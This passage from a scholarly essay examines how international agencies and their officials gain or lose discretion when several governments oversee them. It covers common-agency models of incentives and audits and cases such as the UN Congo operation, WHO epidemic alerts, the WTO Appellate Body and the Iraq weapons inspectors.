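| C | −3.0 | −3.4 | +0.4 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.9 | +0.4 |
| E | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The states' gains and losses add up to 2 million, and each state ends up with a fifth of that, so none of them now has a reason to stop the sampling. If C stood to lose 6 million instead of 3, the total would be minus 1 million, each state would lose 0.2 million, and all five would want the sampling to end. The changes in the grants add up to zero, so the director's budget stays the same, apart from what the states pay her for the work itself. She does what a united group would have told her to do, so the states' quarrel gives her no autonomy.

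This result depends on conditions that real overseers may not meet. The states must know what is at stake for each of them and be able to cut their payments as well as raise them. If C paid the agency nothing to begin with, it has nothing to cut, so A's money cannot reach C this way.

Bernheim and Whinston prove that separate principals can do as well as a united group in three cases: when the agent's favorite action is also the best one for the principals jointly, when she does not care which action she takes, and when she is risk-neutral, meaning that she judges an uncertain income only by its average. In each case, a united group would lose nothing by being unable to watch the agent. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, in *Common Agency and Coordination*, prove a related result for principals and agents with complete information. If each principal's offers truthfully reflect what it would gain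 from each action, the agent takes an efficient action, meaning that no other action could benefit one of them without hurting another. They apply this to interest groups that lobby a government over taxes, where people who make no offer count only as far as the government cares about them.

### Why more overseers mean weaker rewards

The agreeable result no longer holds when the director dislikes risk and the states cannot see how hard she works. The river gets cleaner when she works harder, but also when it rains less or a steelworks closes. If the states pay her by results, her income depends partly on luck, and they have to pay her more on average to accept that risk. They therefore limit the strength of the reward, which is the share of each extra euro of benefit that goes to her. At a strength of 1 she would work as hard as if all the benefit were hers, but she would also bear all the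 risk.

In the simplest version, the agent's pay rises in a straight line with the result, her cost of effort rises with the square of her effort, and the noise is normally distributed. A single number, *k*, then measures how expensive strong rewards are: the product of her aversion to risk, the steepness of her effort costs and the variance of the noise. A united principal sets the strength of the rewards at 1/(1 + *k*).

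Principals acting separately set a lower total strength of rewards than they would together. A state that raises its own reward counts only its own share of the benefit, but it has to cover all the extra compensation for risk, because otherwise the director would quit. Under Bernheim and Whinston's condition for stable offers, each state's reward equals its share of the benefit minus *k* times the total strength *S*. The shares add up to 1, so adding the rewards of *n* states gives *S* = 1 − *nkS*, and therefore *S* = 1/(1 + *nk*).

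With *k* = 1, a united principal sets a strength of 0.50. Five separate states that share the benefit equally each set a strength of one-thirtieth, or about 0.17 in total. The director's effort falls by two-thirds, and the joint gain, after the costs of effort and risk, falls by 44 per cent.

| Number of separate principals | Strength if *k* = 0 | Strength if *k* = 0.25 | Strength if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
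| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The formula does not depend on whether the principals disagree. Five states that want the same clean river still get a strength of 0.17, because each would like the others to pay for the director's motivation. When *k* is zero, as it is for a risk-neutral agent, the number of principals makes no difference.

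Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, credits Avinash Dixit with using a model of this kind in 1996 to explain why public bureaus typically have weak financial incentives. Dixit's argument is even stronger when the principals care about different tasks. Suppose A cares only about farms and B only about ports, and the director's hours are limited. B rewards her for good results at the ports. A would rather she spent those hours on farms, so it pays her a little more when port results are poor. This protects her income against bad luck at the ports and removes part of B's reward. B does the same to A's reward for farm results, so she ends up with a fairly flat salary whatever she does.

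This weakening does not always occur. Bernheim and Whinston's proof that separate principals fall short applies only if the agent works slightly harder when the reward rises slightly. If she has only a few distinct options, and one is far better for the principals than the rest, separate offers can still lead her to choose it. Divided payment may therefore do less harm to the decision whether to inspect a chemical plant at all than to the care inspectors take.

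Bernheim and Whinston also consider how principals could restore the stronger reward. The principals can make their offers to a risk-neutral intermediary, who alone contracts with the agent. For the river states, this might be a fund that collects the five grants and writes one contract with the director. This arrangement fails if any state can still approach her privately, since that state will then undo part of the contract. For the same reason, side payments between states change nothing if those states can still deal with her directly. Alternatively, an outsider can pay the principals according to results, as long as the outsider has no dealings with the agent.

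### Who pays for the audit?

Overseers can also try to find out more before they reward or punish. Suppose an audit of the river agency costs 4 million euros, and its findings would reach all five states and be worth 3 million to each. The audit is worth 15 million in total, but no state will pay 4 million to gain 3. At any cost between 3 and 15 million, the audit won't happen unless the states share the bill. One state would pay for it alone if it cost less than 3 million, and it isn't worth having if it costs more than 15 million.

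Gailmard's own model has two principals, who audit too little when an audit costs more than it is worth to one of them but less than it is worth to both together. A legislature gives an agency only one budget, so each committee has to reward or punish the agency in other ways, such as with favours or a humiliating hearing. Officials care about these because embarrassment damages their relations with interest groups and makes it harder to manage their staff.

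The audit is valuable because the agency knows how hard its job is and the overseers don't. An agency with an easy job can claim that the job is hard and ask for a larger reward. A united overseer reduces the gain from lying by demanding less effort from agencies that report a hard job. Two separate overseers each make this reduction, so the agency's effort is cut twice. In one simple version of the model, difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fully informed overseers would want 1 unit of effort. An agency with a difficulty of 0.2 then supplies 0.8 units to a united overseer and 0.6 to two separate ones. Supplying less effort does not make the agency richer, because the same reduction shrinks what an agency with an easy job can gain by lying. If an audit reveals the true difficulty, even two separate overseers can obtain the full unit.

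Better audits can leave the principals worse off. Suppose an audit costs 2 million euros and learning the truth is worth 10 million to each of two states. If an audit succeeds 70 per cent of the time, each state will pay for its own, because the second audit adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth 2.1 million to the state that orders it. At least one audit then succeeds 91 per cent of the time. If auditors improve until they succeed 75 per cent of the time, a second audit adds less than 19 points, which is worth less than the audit costs, so the second state prefers to wait for the first state's report. The chance of learning the truth falls to 75 per cent, and the states' joint net gain falls from 14.2 million to 13 million. Gailmard proves that such drops occur for a certain range of audit costs.

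Gailmard finds some support in the work of Joel Aberbach, who reported in 1990 that special oversight committees in the US Congress had less developed information networks than committees that also write laws. This fits the model, in which free riding gets worse as oversight becomes a larger part of a committee's work, because findings about an agency help everyone, whereas a committee can claim credit for a new policy. Gailmard calls this evidence suggestive. He also points to a 1946 reform that greatly expanded committee staff to increase oversight, which would make sense if members had been leaving the work to one another. The reform also fits the usual explanation, that legislators gain more from new policies than from monitoring old ones.

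Companies that several towns own together face a similar problem. A town with a tenth of the shares pays the full cost of going through the accounts but receives only a tenth of any saving. Rune Sørensen's 2007 study of refuse collection in Norway found that dispersed municipal ownership was associated with lower cost efficiency. Free riding would produce this result, but slow or muddled voting could too, because part-owners usually also take some decisions by joint vote, as a collective principal. In any case, a high price for refuse collection is a sign of shirking or waste, and we can't infer from it whether the company took on work that its owners never wanted.

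### Too many audits and conflicting orders

Free riding depends on principals learning from one another's audits. If the river states keep their findings secret, each has to pay for its own audit. Suppose an audit still costs 4 million euros but is worth 5 million to each state. The five states then spend 20 million to learn what one of them could have learned for 4 million. If each audit also takes up six weeks of the director's senior staff's time, the staff lose more than half the year. Gailmard notes that even principals who share their findings may order too many audits if they fail to coordinate.

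An agent whom five overseers can each reward or punish has less freedom than one with a single overseer. She has to keep records in five formats and answer the same question five times, and any of the five may notice a problem. Overlapping oversight can lead overseers to neglect one agency and harass another, depending on how much work it takes to investigate and whether they share their findings.

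Conflicting orders restrict the director further. She can add up the rewards for each activity and choose the one that pays best, but when each principal enforces its own condition, she can only do what satisfies all of them. Suppose A's grant requires at least 60 farm visits a year, C's allows at most 80 and D's at most 70. She can make between 60 and 70 visits. If D lowers its limit to 50, no number satisfies everyone, and she has to give up either A's 10 million euros or D's.

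When each state sets its own conditions on grants that the director can't do without, greater disagreement among the states reduces her discretion. This reverses the result from the voting model, where the board needs four votes of five to correct her and greater disagreement increases her discretion.

### Richer contracts

The rewards so far have been simple rates of pay, but a principal may also offer the agent a menu of options or keep part of the decision for later. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) examines which menus competing principals would choose by splitting the problem into several problems with one principal each. In each of these, the rivals' menus matter only because they affect how attractive the agent finds the options on this principal's menu. The analyst then has to check that the separate solutions are compatible. If the agent is indifferent between two combinations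 of options, one principal may need her to choose the first and another the second, and then the solutions do not form a stable outcome.

The method works most cleanly when each principal cares only about its own dealings with the agent and about what kind of agent she is, as would be the case if each river state paid for inspections on its own stretch and took no interest in the rest. Farm sampling that affects all five states would not meet this condition. When principals care about one another's outcomes, Feng needs further assumptions about how the agent would choose from menus that nobody offers in equilibrium, which he stresses do not follow from rational behaviour alone. His neatest results therefore apply when principals divide up an agent's services, and extend to a dispute over one common policy only under those further assumptions.

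In one application, Feng studies how much discretion two principals grant when each controls one part of a policy and the agent cares about the sum of the parts. In some equilibria, one principal offers a short list of fixed regimes and the other lets the agent adjust freely within whichever regime she picks. On the river, one state might let the director choose among three inspection schedules while the other lets her freely set the number of laboratory tests. She would have wide discretion over the tests and little over the schedule, as both states intended. Feng also shows that a menu may include options that no agent ever takes, because they deter a rival principal from changing its own menu. A researcher who looked only at the grants an agency had accepted would miss the influence of these unused options.

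Timing and publicity matter when principals keep some decisions for themselves. Two states on a river can illustrate a small example from Han and Xiong (2023), *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*. The downstream state decides whether to pay for a clean-up, and the upstream state decides whether to do its part. If the downstream state pays and the upstream state does its part, each gains 1. If the downstream state pays but the upstream state does nothing, the upstream state gains 8 and the downstream state loses 8. If the downstream state doesn't pay, neither gains anything. The agent wants whatever the upstream state wants.

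Under a standard contract, the downstream state puts "pay" on its menu and lets the agent choose. The upstream state then commits to doing nothing, the agent picks "pay", and cooperation breaks down. If the downstream state instead reserves its decision until it has seen the upstream state's contract, it can refuse to pay when the upstream state has committed to doing nothing, and cooperation becomes stable. This works in the example because the contracts are public. Han and Xiong prove that if both the contracts and the agent's messages are private, principals gain nothing by reserving a choice. So publishing grant agreements may help divided principals cooperate, even if it tells them nothing new about the agent's work.

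### When does the agency's role grow?

Weak rewards, missing audits and conflicting orders all reduce the principals' control. Whether they also enlarge the agency's mandate depends largely on what the director would do if left alone. Suppose an hour of her time at a factory is worth 100 euros to the five states together. With *k* = 1, a united principal would give her 50 euros of that, and five separate states would give her about 17. If she values an hour of farm sampling at 30 euros, she stays at the factory under the united principal but samples farms under the separate states. If she instead values an hour at home at 30 euros, the separate states' weak reward leaves her idle. (This example holds the rewards fixed, although states that knew her preferences might adjust them.) Dixit's result therefore predicts mandate expansion only for agents with a mission of their own and the budget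 to pursue it.

Free riding on audits should protect an agency that works slowly at its assigned tasks more than one that expands them in public view. An agency that moves into a new field affects new people, who complain. Farmers who object to the director's samples will tell their governments, which then learn about the sampling without an audit. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight. Gailmard reconciles it with his own argument by suggesting that interest groups may not know how hard an agency's job is. A farmer or factory owner can't tell whether fifty inspectors should have made 100 visits instead of 60.

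A principal can expand the agency's mandate most directly by paying for the extra work. Suppose farm sampling costs 1 million euros a year and is worth 4 million to state A, while each of the other four states would lose 1.5 million by it. If a board had to approve new work, A would lose the vote by four to one. If A can make its own grant, it can pay for the sampling without the board's approval. The others would lose 6 million between them, and they could outbid A by offering the director a little over 3 million to refuse. If each made a truthful offer, as in the model of Dixit and colleagues, they would succeed. But if each expects the other three to offer nothing, it would have to pay more than 3 million to avoid a loss of 1.5 million. None of them then makes an offer, and the agency samples farms against the wishes of four of its five overseers.

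## How does an agent turn its overseers' disagreement into a larger role?

Weak control leads to a larger role only if the agent's staff want more than their original assignment and have some way of getting it.

### What the staff want

Cortell and Peterson look at who the staff are, whereas scholars who model delegation usually assume that staff want larger budgets or more authority. Doctors who spend their careers at the World Health Organization (WHO) share ideas about good medicine, and some come to see themselves as serving the world's patients as well as its governments. Officials on loan from national ministries are less likely to form a common view of their own. But career staff are also cautious because they know that governments pay for the organisation, and Cortell and Peterson concede that they cannot predict whether ambition or caution will prevail.

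The WHO's leaders have sometimes held it back from a larger role. In 1983 Director-General Halfdan Mahler warned developing countries in its assembly that they could destroy the organisation by drawing it into matters beyond its constitution. In 1989 the United States threatened to withhold its contribution, a quarter of the budget, if the assembly admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization. Mahler's successor, Hiroshi Nakajima, lobbied the badly divided members and negotiated a compromise to keep the organisation out of the dispute.

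### How an agent enlarges its role

In *How agents matter*, Hawkins and Jacoby (2006) complained that theorists had described principals' controls in detail but said little about how agents get around them. Agents hide what they know and do, but they also use some strategies that are quite open.

One strategy an agent can use openly is to interpret a vague mandate broadly. Governments that disagree often settle on vague wording because at least one of them would refuse to sign a precise text. The agent then usually has to decide what the wording means in a particular case.

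An agent can also make commitments that are hard for its overseers to reverse. On the river board, a special session was as bad for each state as a 5-point shift in policy away from what it wanted, which let the director set policy at 55 instead of 50. Suppose she also signs long leases on farm laboratories and hires chemists on generous redundancy terms, so that any cut would be as bad for each state as a further 10-point shift. She can then go to 65, provided that she signs the leases before the states notice.

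Staff also influence what their overseers know. The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes through panels, and in *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?*, Pauwelyn and Pelc describe how its secretariat does much of the panels' work. The secretariat helps select the panelists, writes "issue papers" for them, takes part in their internal deliberations and drafts rulings. Panelists can reject a draft, but they start from the secretariat's account of the case.

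An agent can also draw on supporters outside its board, who may provide information, publicity or money. Hawkins and Jacoby (2007), in *Agent permeability, principal delegation and the European Court of Human Rights*, argue that an agent more open to interested third parties is harder for its principals to control. In 1987 the WHO raised 37 million dollars for its AIDS programme on top of its regular budget, so the programme's growth did not depend only on what the assembly was willing to fund.

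Finally, officials can help to design new organisations and write a place for themselves into the rules.

Few of these strategies require the overseers to disagree. An agent can most safely interpret its mandate broadly when the board lacks the votes to correct it, but the leases protect the agent even from a united board, and a united board can still depend on staff for information. Attributing an agent's growth to division therefore requires evidence that united overseers would have stopped it.

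### The Congo: a mandate in one paragraph

The UN operation in the Congo, from July 1960 to June 1964, began with broad agreement and then divided the superpowers. The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened without the government's consent, and the mining province of Katanga had declared independence under Moïse Tshombe. President Joseph Kasa-Vubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba asked the UN for military help. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld called the Security Council together on his own initiative, as Article 99 of the UN Charter allows.

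The main paragraph of the Council's resolution authorised Hammarskjöld to provide "such military assistance, as may be necessary", in consultation with the Congolese government, until the country's own forces could do their job. Hammarskjöld (1961) read it out to an Oxford audience the following year in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. The paragraph set no size for the force and no date for its departure, and it did not mention Katanga. Hammarskjöld called the resolution unanimous. Nobody voted against it, but Britain, France and Nationalist China abstained.

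He supplied much of the missing detail himself. Before the vote, he told the Council that he would follow the principles developed for the UN force sent to Egypt in 1956, under which soldiers fired only in self-defence and took no side in internal disputes. At the Council's request, he later wrote out how these principles applied to the Congo, and the Council approved his text. The text still left what he called "wide gaps", and he returned to the Council several times to ask whether members accepted his interpretation.

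The first serious test came in Katanga, where Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister, wanted UN troops to end the secession by force. Hammarskjöld refused, saying it was an internal conflict. On 9 August the Council supported him by nine votes to none, with two abstentions. UN troops were to enter Katanga but not to influence the outcome of any internal conflict. So far, Hammarskjöld's reading of his instructions had made the operation smaller than Lumumba wanted.

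Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister, turned to the Soviet Union, which sent him aircraft and lorries, while the United States backed President Kasa-Vubu. On 5 September the two men dismissed each other from office. Hammarskjöld had instructions to consult the Congolese government, but there were now two, each with supporters on the Security Council.

Andrew Cordier, the American official temporarily in charge of the mission, closed the main airports that night and shut the capital's radio station the next day. The stated purpose was to prevent civil war. The closures applied to both sides but hurt Lumumba more, because he could no longer fly in loyal troops or address the country, while Kasa-Vubu could broadcast from Brazzaville across the river. No resolution had mentioned airports or radio stations, so the UN staff had themselves made a decision with large political effects.

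### From the Council to the Assembly

On 17 September the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution that supported Hammarskjöld's conduct of the operation. The United States then moved to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, where each member has one vote and no veto. The Council treated the motion as procedural, so the Soviet Union could not veto it, and it passed by eight votes to two. Three days later the Assembly voted 70 to none, with 11 abstentions, to ask Hammarskjöld to continue "vigorous action".

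The July mandate would remain in force until the members revoked it, so the Soviet veto could block new orders from the Council but could not end the operation. Hammarskjöld's supporters moved the question to a larger collective principal, in which the Soviet Union's allies were a small minority, and this gave him fresh approval. Although the move suited the Secretary-General, it was the states that made it.

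Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, responded in the Assembly on 23 September by proposing to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states, who would have to act by agreement. The operation would then have needed the consent of all three blocs to continue, instead of continuing until a majority stopped it. Khrushchev's "troika" would therefore have directly addressed the loss of control he complained of, but it would also have caused frequent paralysis. Most neutral governments did not support it.

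In February 1961 news came that Lumumba's enemies had killed him in Katanga. Three member states, Ceylon, Liberia and the United Arab Republic, wrote and proposed a resolution that urged the UN to prevent civil war, by force "if necessary, in the last resort". It also called for the removal of Belgian and other foreign soldiers and mercenaries. The Council adopted it on 21 February by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and France abstaining. It was the largest single extension of the mandate to that point.

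### What should an official do when the members disagree?

By the time Hammarskjöld spoke at Oxford on 30 May 1961, the Soviet government was demanding his removal. He opened with a remark attributed to Khrushchev, that there are neutral countries but no neutral men. If that were true, he said, the idea of an international civil service would be mistaken.

Hammarskjöld contrasted his position with that of officials at the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the wars. They had followed the British civil service in avoiding political judgements, which works only if a higher authority can always make the political decisions. The UN Charter, however, lets the Council and the Assembly give the Secretary-General other functions, including politically contested ones. In the most controversial cases they gave him very general mandates, which expressed "the bare minimum of agreement attainable".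 That agreement often disappeared when he had to settle a particular case.

Hammarskjöld thought an official must then refer the question back to the members whenever feasible, but there may be no majority for any particular answer, and members who know this may not bother to meet. The official could also stop work until they decide, but Hammarskjöld rejected this as an "easy refuge". The members had properly adopted a resolution and could always tell him to stop carrying it out. Until they did, he thought himself legally bound to continue, even if almost any choice about the force would offend someone.

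To keep his personal opinions out of the result, he relied on the Charter, international law and earlier UN decisions. He consulted national delegations in private and set up an advisory committee on the Congo, made up of governments that were closely involved in the operation and held different political views. Some discretion would always remain, and in using it the official had to watch his own sympathies, as a judge does. If he did so honestly, a clash with a particular interest was a sign of his neutrality.

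The argument is strongest against the idea that doing nothing is neutral. If Hammarskjöld had suspended the operation in September 1960, he would have changed the balance between Lumumba and Kasa-Vubu just as surely as Cordier did. The argument's weak point is its assurance that members can always tell him to stop. That takes a majority, and in the Council also the consent of every permanent member, so the safeguard is hardest to use when members are most divided. A Secretary-General who follows this rule will therefore decide more himself as disagreement among his overseers grows, whether or not he is ambitious.

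The other difficulty is that governments cannot observe a person's motives. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, delivered after Hammarskjöld's death, said that he had only one master, the United Nations. The Soviet government thought he had carried out the wishes of the Western majority. A loyal agent of a collective principal and an agent captured by the majority's strongest member both look this way to the members who lose the votes, and Hammarskjöld's integrity was evidence only to those who already trusted him.

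### Who ordered the larger role?

The operation's own officials pushed hardest in Katanga. In August 1961 UN troops began to round up the foreign officers in Tshombe's forces, as the Council had requested in its February resolution. A second and more ambitious action on 13 September led to heavy fighting, and historians still dispute how much of the action Hammarskjöld had approved. He died in a plane crash on the night of 17 September, on his way to meet Tshombe. In November the Council authorised force to arrest and deport the mercenaries, again on a proposal by Ceylon, Liberia and the United Arab Republic. UN troops ended the secession in January 1963.

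| Step | Who began it | What the members decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the force, July 1960 | The Congolese government asked, and Hammarskjöld called the Council | Authorised it beforehand, 8–0 |
| Refusing to fight for Lumumba in Katanga, August 1960 | Hammarskjöld | Endorsed his reading, 9–0 |
| Closing airports and the radio, September 1960 | Cordier | No prior vote; the Assembly later backed the operation as a whole, 70–0 |
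| Force as a last resort to prevent civil war, February 1961 | Three member states | Authorised it beforehand, 9–0 |
| Fighting in Katanga, September 1961 | UN officials, citing the February resolution | No prior vote on the action itself |
| Force against mercenaries, November 1961 | Three member states | Authorised it, 9–0, after the September fighting |

States therefore ordered most of the growth in the operation's formal powers. Between resolutions, the secretariat used its autonomy to decide which side to recognise, what to close and when to move. These choices mattered a great deal in the Congo, but they do not fit the model of an official who expands his own mandate while his overseers are deadlocked. The September fighting comes closest, because UN personnel acted first and received clearer authority two months later, though even then they could point to an earlier instruction.

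Governments that could not stop the operation could still refuse to pay for it. The Assembly had charged its cost, about 400 million dollars over four years, to all members. The Soviet Union and France, among others, would not contribute. Each could withhold its money without the others' agreement, as a dissatisfied grant-giver could.

The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether this spending and the cost of the earlier force in Egypt counted as "expenses of the Organization", which all members must share. In its Certain Expenses opinion of July 1962, the Court said yes by nine votes to five. The majority held that the Security Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, so the Assembly could also act. They also found that the Council and the Assembly had repeatedly considered, confirmed and ratified what the Secretary-General did in the Congo, so he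 had not usurped the Council's powers. The finding supports the view that the members ordered most of the expansion, but much of this approval came after he had acted, when refusing it would have meant abandoning an army in the field.

The opinion favored the Congo operation but was only advisory, and the Soviet Union and France still did not pay. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the Assembly. To avoid a confrontation over this penalty, members got through almost the entire 1964–65 session without voting, and in August 1965 the United States stopped demanding that it be applied. By then the Council had followed the Congo operation with a force in Cyprus, which had to keep asking for permission and money because its mandate lasted only three months and its funding was voluntary.

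### Alerts and rulings that nobody could stop

The WHO's work on epidemics gives a clearer example of staff who acted first. International regulations required states to report cholera, plague and yellow fever, but the WHO had no authority to publish what it learned from other sources. In 1970, when the government of Guinea refused to report a cholera outbreak, Director-General Marcelino Candau announced it anyway. As Cortell and Peterson recount, he admitted going outside the regulations and justified this by appealing to the broader aims in the WHO's constitution.

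The staff did not repeat this for decades, but in 1997 they began to use a network that searched unofficial sources for signs of outbreaks. The assembly formally approved the practice only in 2001. The regulations did not cover the respiratory disease SARS, but when it spread in 2003, the staff publicly accused China of denying them access to Guangdong province and advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto and other places. China and Canada complained about the travel warnings.

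Disagreement among the members explains little of this. No rule let them veto a health alert in advance, so even if united they could only have responded afterwards. When the assembly met that May, it voted unanimously to let the director-general use unofficial reports and issue alerts, approving a practice it had not asked for. An agent that exceeds its mandate may serve its principals well. In *Beyond institutional design*, Lall (2017) argues from a quantitative data set that states' pursuit of narrow national interests, rather than wayward officials, is the main obstacle to good performance in international organisations.

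The WTO provides a better test, because many members objected and failed to get their way. Its Appellate Body, a standing group of seven, hears appeals from the dispute panels, and its rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. In the late 1990s it decided that it could accept written arguments from non-governmental organisations. Cortell and Peterson report that the vast majority of members opposed this. Mexico's representative pointed out that governments had discussed the idea while negotiating the treaty and deliberately left it out. But the United States and a few others supported the decision, which was enough to protect it.

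Here the voting rule worked as the spatial model predicts. Yet in November 2000 the Appellate Body published a procedure for outside groups to make submissions in a case about asbestos. The members held a special meeting, and its chairman told the judges to exercise "extreme caution". The judges then rejected all 17 submissions they had received under the procedure, even though the objectors still lacked the consensus to overrule them and the United States still wanted outside groups to take part. Cortell and Peterson think the judges feared for their standing with the governments whose disputes they settled. An agent that needs its principals' respect can stop well short of what their disagreement would let it do.

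The WTO's secretariat gained much less from the same divided membership. Many of its roughly 550 staff believed in free trade, but it had no power to decide anything without the members, and Cortell and Peterson conclude that it could rarely act on its views. The later work by Pauwelyn and Pelc qualifies this, since staff who draft rulings may influence them without formal power. Pelc (2022), in *Counterfactuals and Contingency in WTO Dispute Settlement History*, likewise gives the secretariat a key part in the dispute system's development, which states largely failed to anticipate. That influence came from expertise and control of the paperwork, and would probably have existed under a united membership too.

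The consensus rule protected the Appellate Body's rulings because no government could overturn one by itself. But the same rule let any member block the appointment of new judges. The United States did so, and by December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear an appeal. *You're Fired!* (Zaccaria 2022) treats this as a case of a powerful state using opportunities built into the court's design.

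Cortell and Peterson (2006) stress in *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?*, a later version of their study, that the travel warnings and the rulings on outside groups were exceptions. Most of the time, both organisations did roughly what their members intended, even where the rules allowed them to do otherwise.

### The officials who designed the body they opposed

The origin of UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV and AIDS, shows how much influence officials can gain when their principals agree. By the early 1990s the WHO and five other organisations, including the World Bank and the children's agency UNICEF, each ran a separate AIDS programme. In 1993 the United States, the Netherlands, Sweden and other donors decided that a single new body should take over. Officials in all six organisations opposed the plan. The donors threatened to cut off funding, then let the same officials design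 the new body.

*International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen 2012) explains this with a formal model. Principals normally give less discretion to agents who disagree with them. But these officials had knowledge and local contacts that the donors lacked, and they stood to lose their own programmes if the new body succeeded. They could attend the meetings without contributing anything useful.

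Suppose, to use invented figures, that the donors value a competent design at 20 if it follows their own terms and 15 if it follows the officials' terms, and a botched one at nothing. The officials gain 4 from a body built to the donors' wishes or 12 from one built to their own, but doing the work properly takes effort that they count as a loss of 10. If the donors dictate the terms, the officials hold back and the donors get nothing. If the donors leave the design to the officials, the officials come out 2 ahead and the donors get 15. If the officials counted the effort as a loss of only 3, they would help even on the donors' terms, and the donors would not need to give way.

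The officials first wanted to choose the board themselves. The final board, which began work in 1996, had 22 rotating seats for states, permanent seats for the six organisations, and five seats for civil society groups. No UN body had previously reserved seats on its governing board for such groups. The officials gained a lasting position in the new organisation, but their role did not grow overall because they also lost control of their separate programmes.

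Because the donors were united, this case shows that expertise can give officials influence over principals who know what they want and control the money, but it is a poor example of agents exploiting a quarrel. It is less clear how often officials gain such influence. Johnson and Urpelainen examined 180 randomly selected organisations and found that international officials had taken part in creating about 65 per cent of them. In most of these cases, however, there was evidence only that the officials had provided support services while states negotiated. They had a documented say in the design of about 35 organisations, or roughly a fifth of the sample.

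Division plays a larger part in another of their cases. The OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries, administered an oil stockpile. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, its Secretary-General could not release the oil because the rules required unanimity and France and Britain withheld their consent. His staff already wanted a stronger institution for energy policy. In 1974 they worked with 17 of the 24 members to create the International Energy Agency, and secured the OECD Secretary-General's right to nominate its head. The staff gained a role in the new organisation by helping the majority overcome the deadlock.

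## What happened when rival powers shared weapons inspectors?

Governments press weapons inspectors harder than they press trade judges or health officials, because an inspector's report can help start or prevent a war. The overseers of the inspectors in Iraq between 1991 and 2003 included rival powers that wanted opposite findings.

### Nine votes and no veto

In late 2002 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and wanted the UN Security Council to authorise force. A Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it by voting against it. The Council relied on two agencies to find out whether Iraq still had banned weapons. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM in 1999, covered chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered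 nuclear weapons. Tierney stresses that both agencies could monitor but not enforce. They could visit sites, interview Iraqis and report on compliance, but only governments could act if Iraq failed to comply.

The reports mattered because hesitant governments were unlikely to vote for war without them, and many of those governments' voters cared about the Council's approval. Tierney cites a 2003 Gallup poll in which support for a war in Canada was 10 per cent without a Council resolution and 56 per cent with one. The corresponding figures were 7 and 34 per cent in France, and 9 and 48 per cent in Germany.

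US officials pressed the inspectors to report that Iraq was in breach of its obligations. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNMOVIC, gave them some of what they wanted in January 2003, when he told the UN Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February and March he reported better cooperation and said the remaining work would take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Neither man certified that Iraq had disarmed, and neither reported finding the stockpiles the United States said were there. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain abandoned a resolution authorising force, and the invasion began three days later.

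The US government could not order Blix to write a different report. Only the Council could change his instructions, and France or Russia could have vetoed an order to be harsher, just as the United States could have vetoed an order to declare Iraq clean. Tierney says new orders needed the support of all five permanent members and at least four of the others. Strictly, though, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, as Russia, China and France did when the Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999.

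The Council had also removed some of the informal ways governments could influence the inspectors. It had appointed UNSCOM's staff outside the normal UN personnel rules, and UNSCOM's deputy head had always been an American. When it designed UNMOVIC, it abolished the deputy's post, put the staff under ordinary UN rules and had Blix report through the Secretary-General. Iraq's oil sales funded UNMOVIC, so no government could threaten to withhold a contribution. The United States could still supply or withhold intelligence and criticise Blix in public, but it could not cut off his funding or dismiss him.

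Some people in Washington concluded that the inspectors were incompetent, biased or corrupt. Tierney thinks they mistook one member of the Council for the inspectors' principal, which was the Council as a whole. The Council had told the inspectors to find out whether Iraq had disarmed and to report back. Tierney calls the case a delegation success, because the inspectors did this, and a policy failure, because the governments then disagreed over how to respond and the result was a war.

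Tierney's main evidence that the inspectors did their job well comes from after the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, a US team with thousands of staff and access to every site, spent more in one year than UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the IAEA had spent on Iraq in twelve, and it found no stockpiles of banned weapons. He infers that the inspectors had been highly effective, which is a little generous. The Survey Group's findings show that Blix and ElBaradei were right not to report weapons they had not found. But in March 2003 Blix still had a long list of unanswered questions and did not know that Iraq had disarmed.

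### Were the inspectors faithful or merely out of reach?

An agent that resists one powerful overseer may be carrying out its mandate or following its own preferences. To tell which, we need a case where the official's own view and the mandate differed, as they did for Blix. He wrote in his memoir, *Disarming Iraq*, that he had a gut feeling Iraq still had prohibited weapons but kept it to himself. His reports covered only what the inspectors had seen and what Iraq had failed to explain.

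A memoir is a self-interested source, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In February 2003 Blix directly applied the 150-kilometre limit in the Council's 1991 text when he ordered Iraq to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, some of which had flown further in tests.

The record of UNSCOM in the 1990s is harder to interpret. The US representative objected when UNSCOM set up a unit to analyse the intelligence that the Council let it request from governments, but could not find enough support to prevent it. Russia later failed to stop UNSCOM from creating the concealment unit. In 1998 French and Russian officials complained that the inspections were too aggressive. According to Tierney, UNSCOM refused all such requests to soften its methods unless the whole Council gave the order, and the Council rarely agreed to give one.

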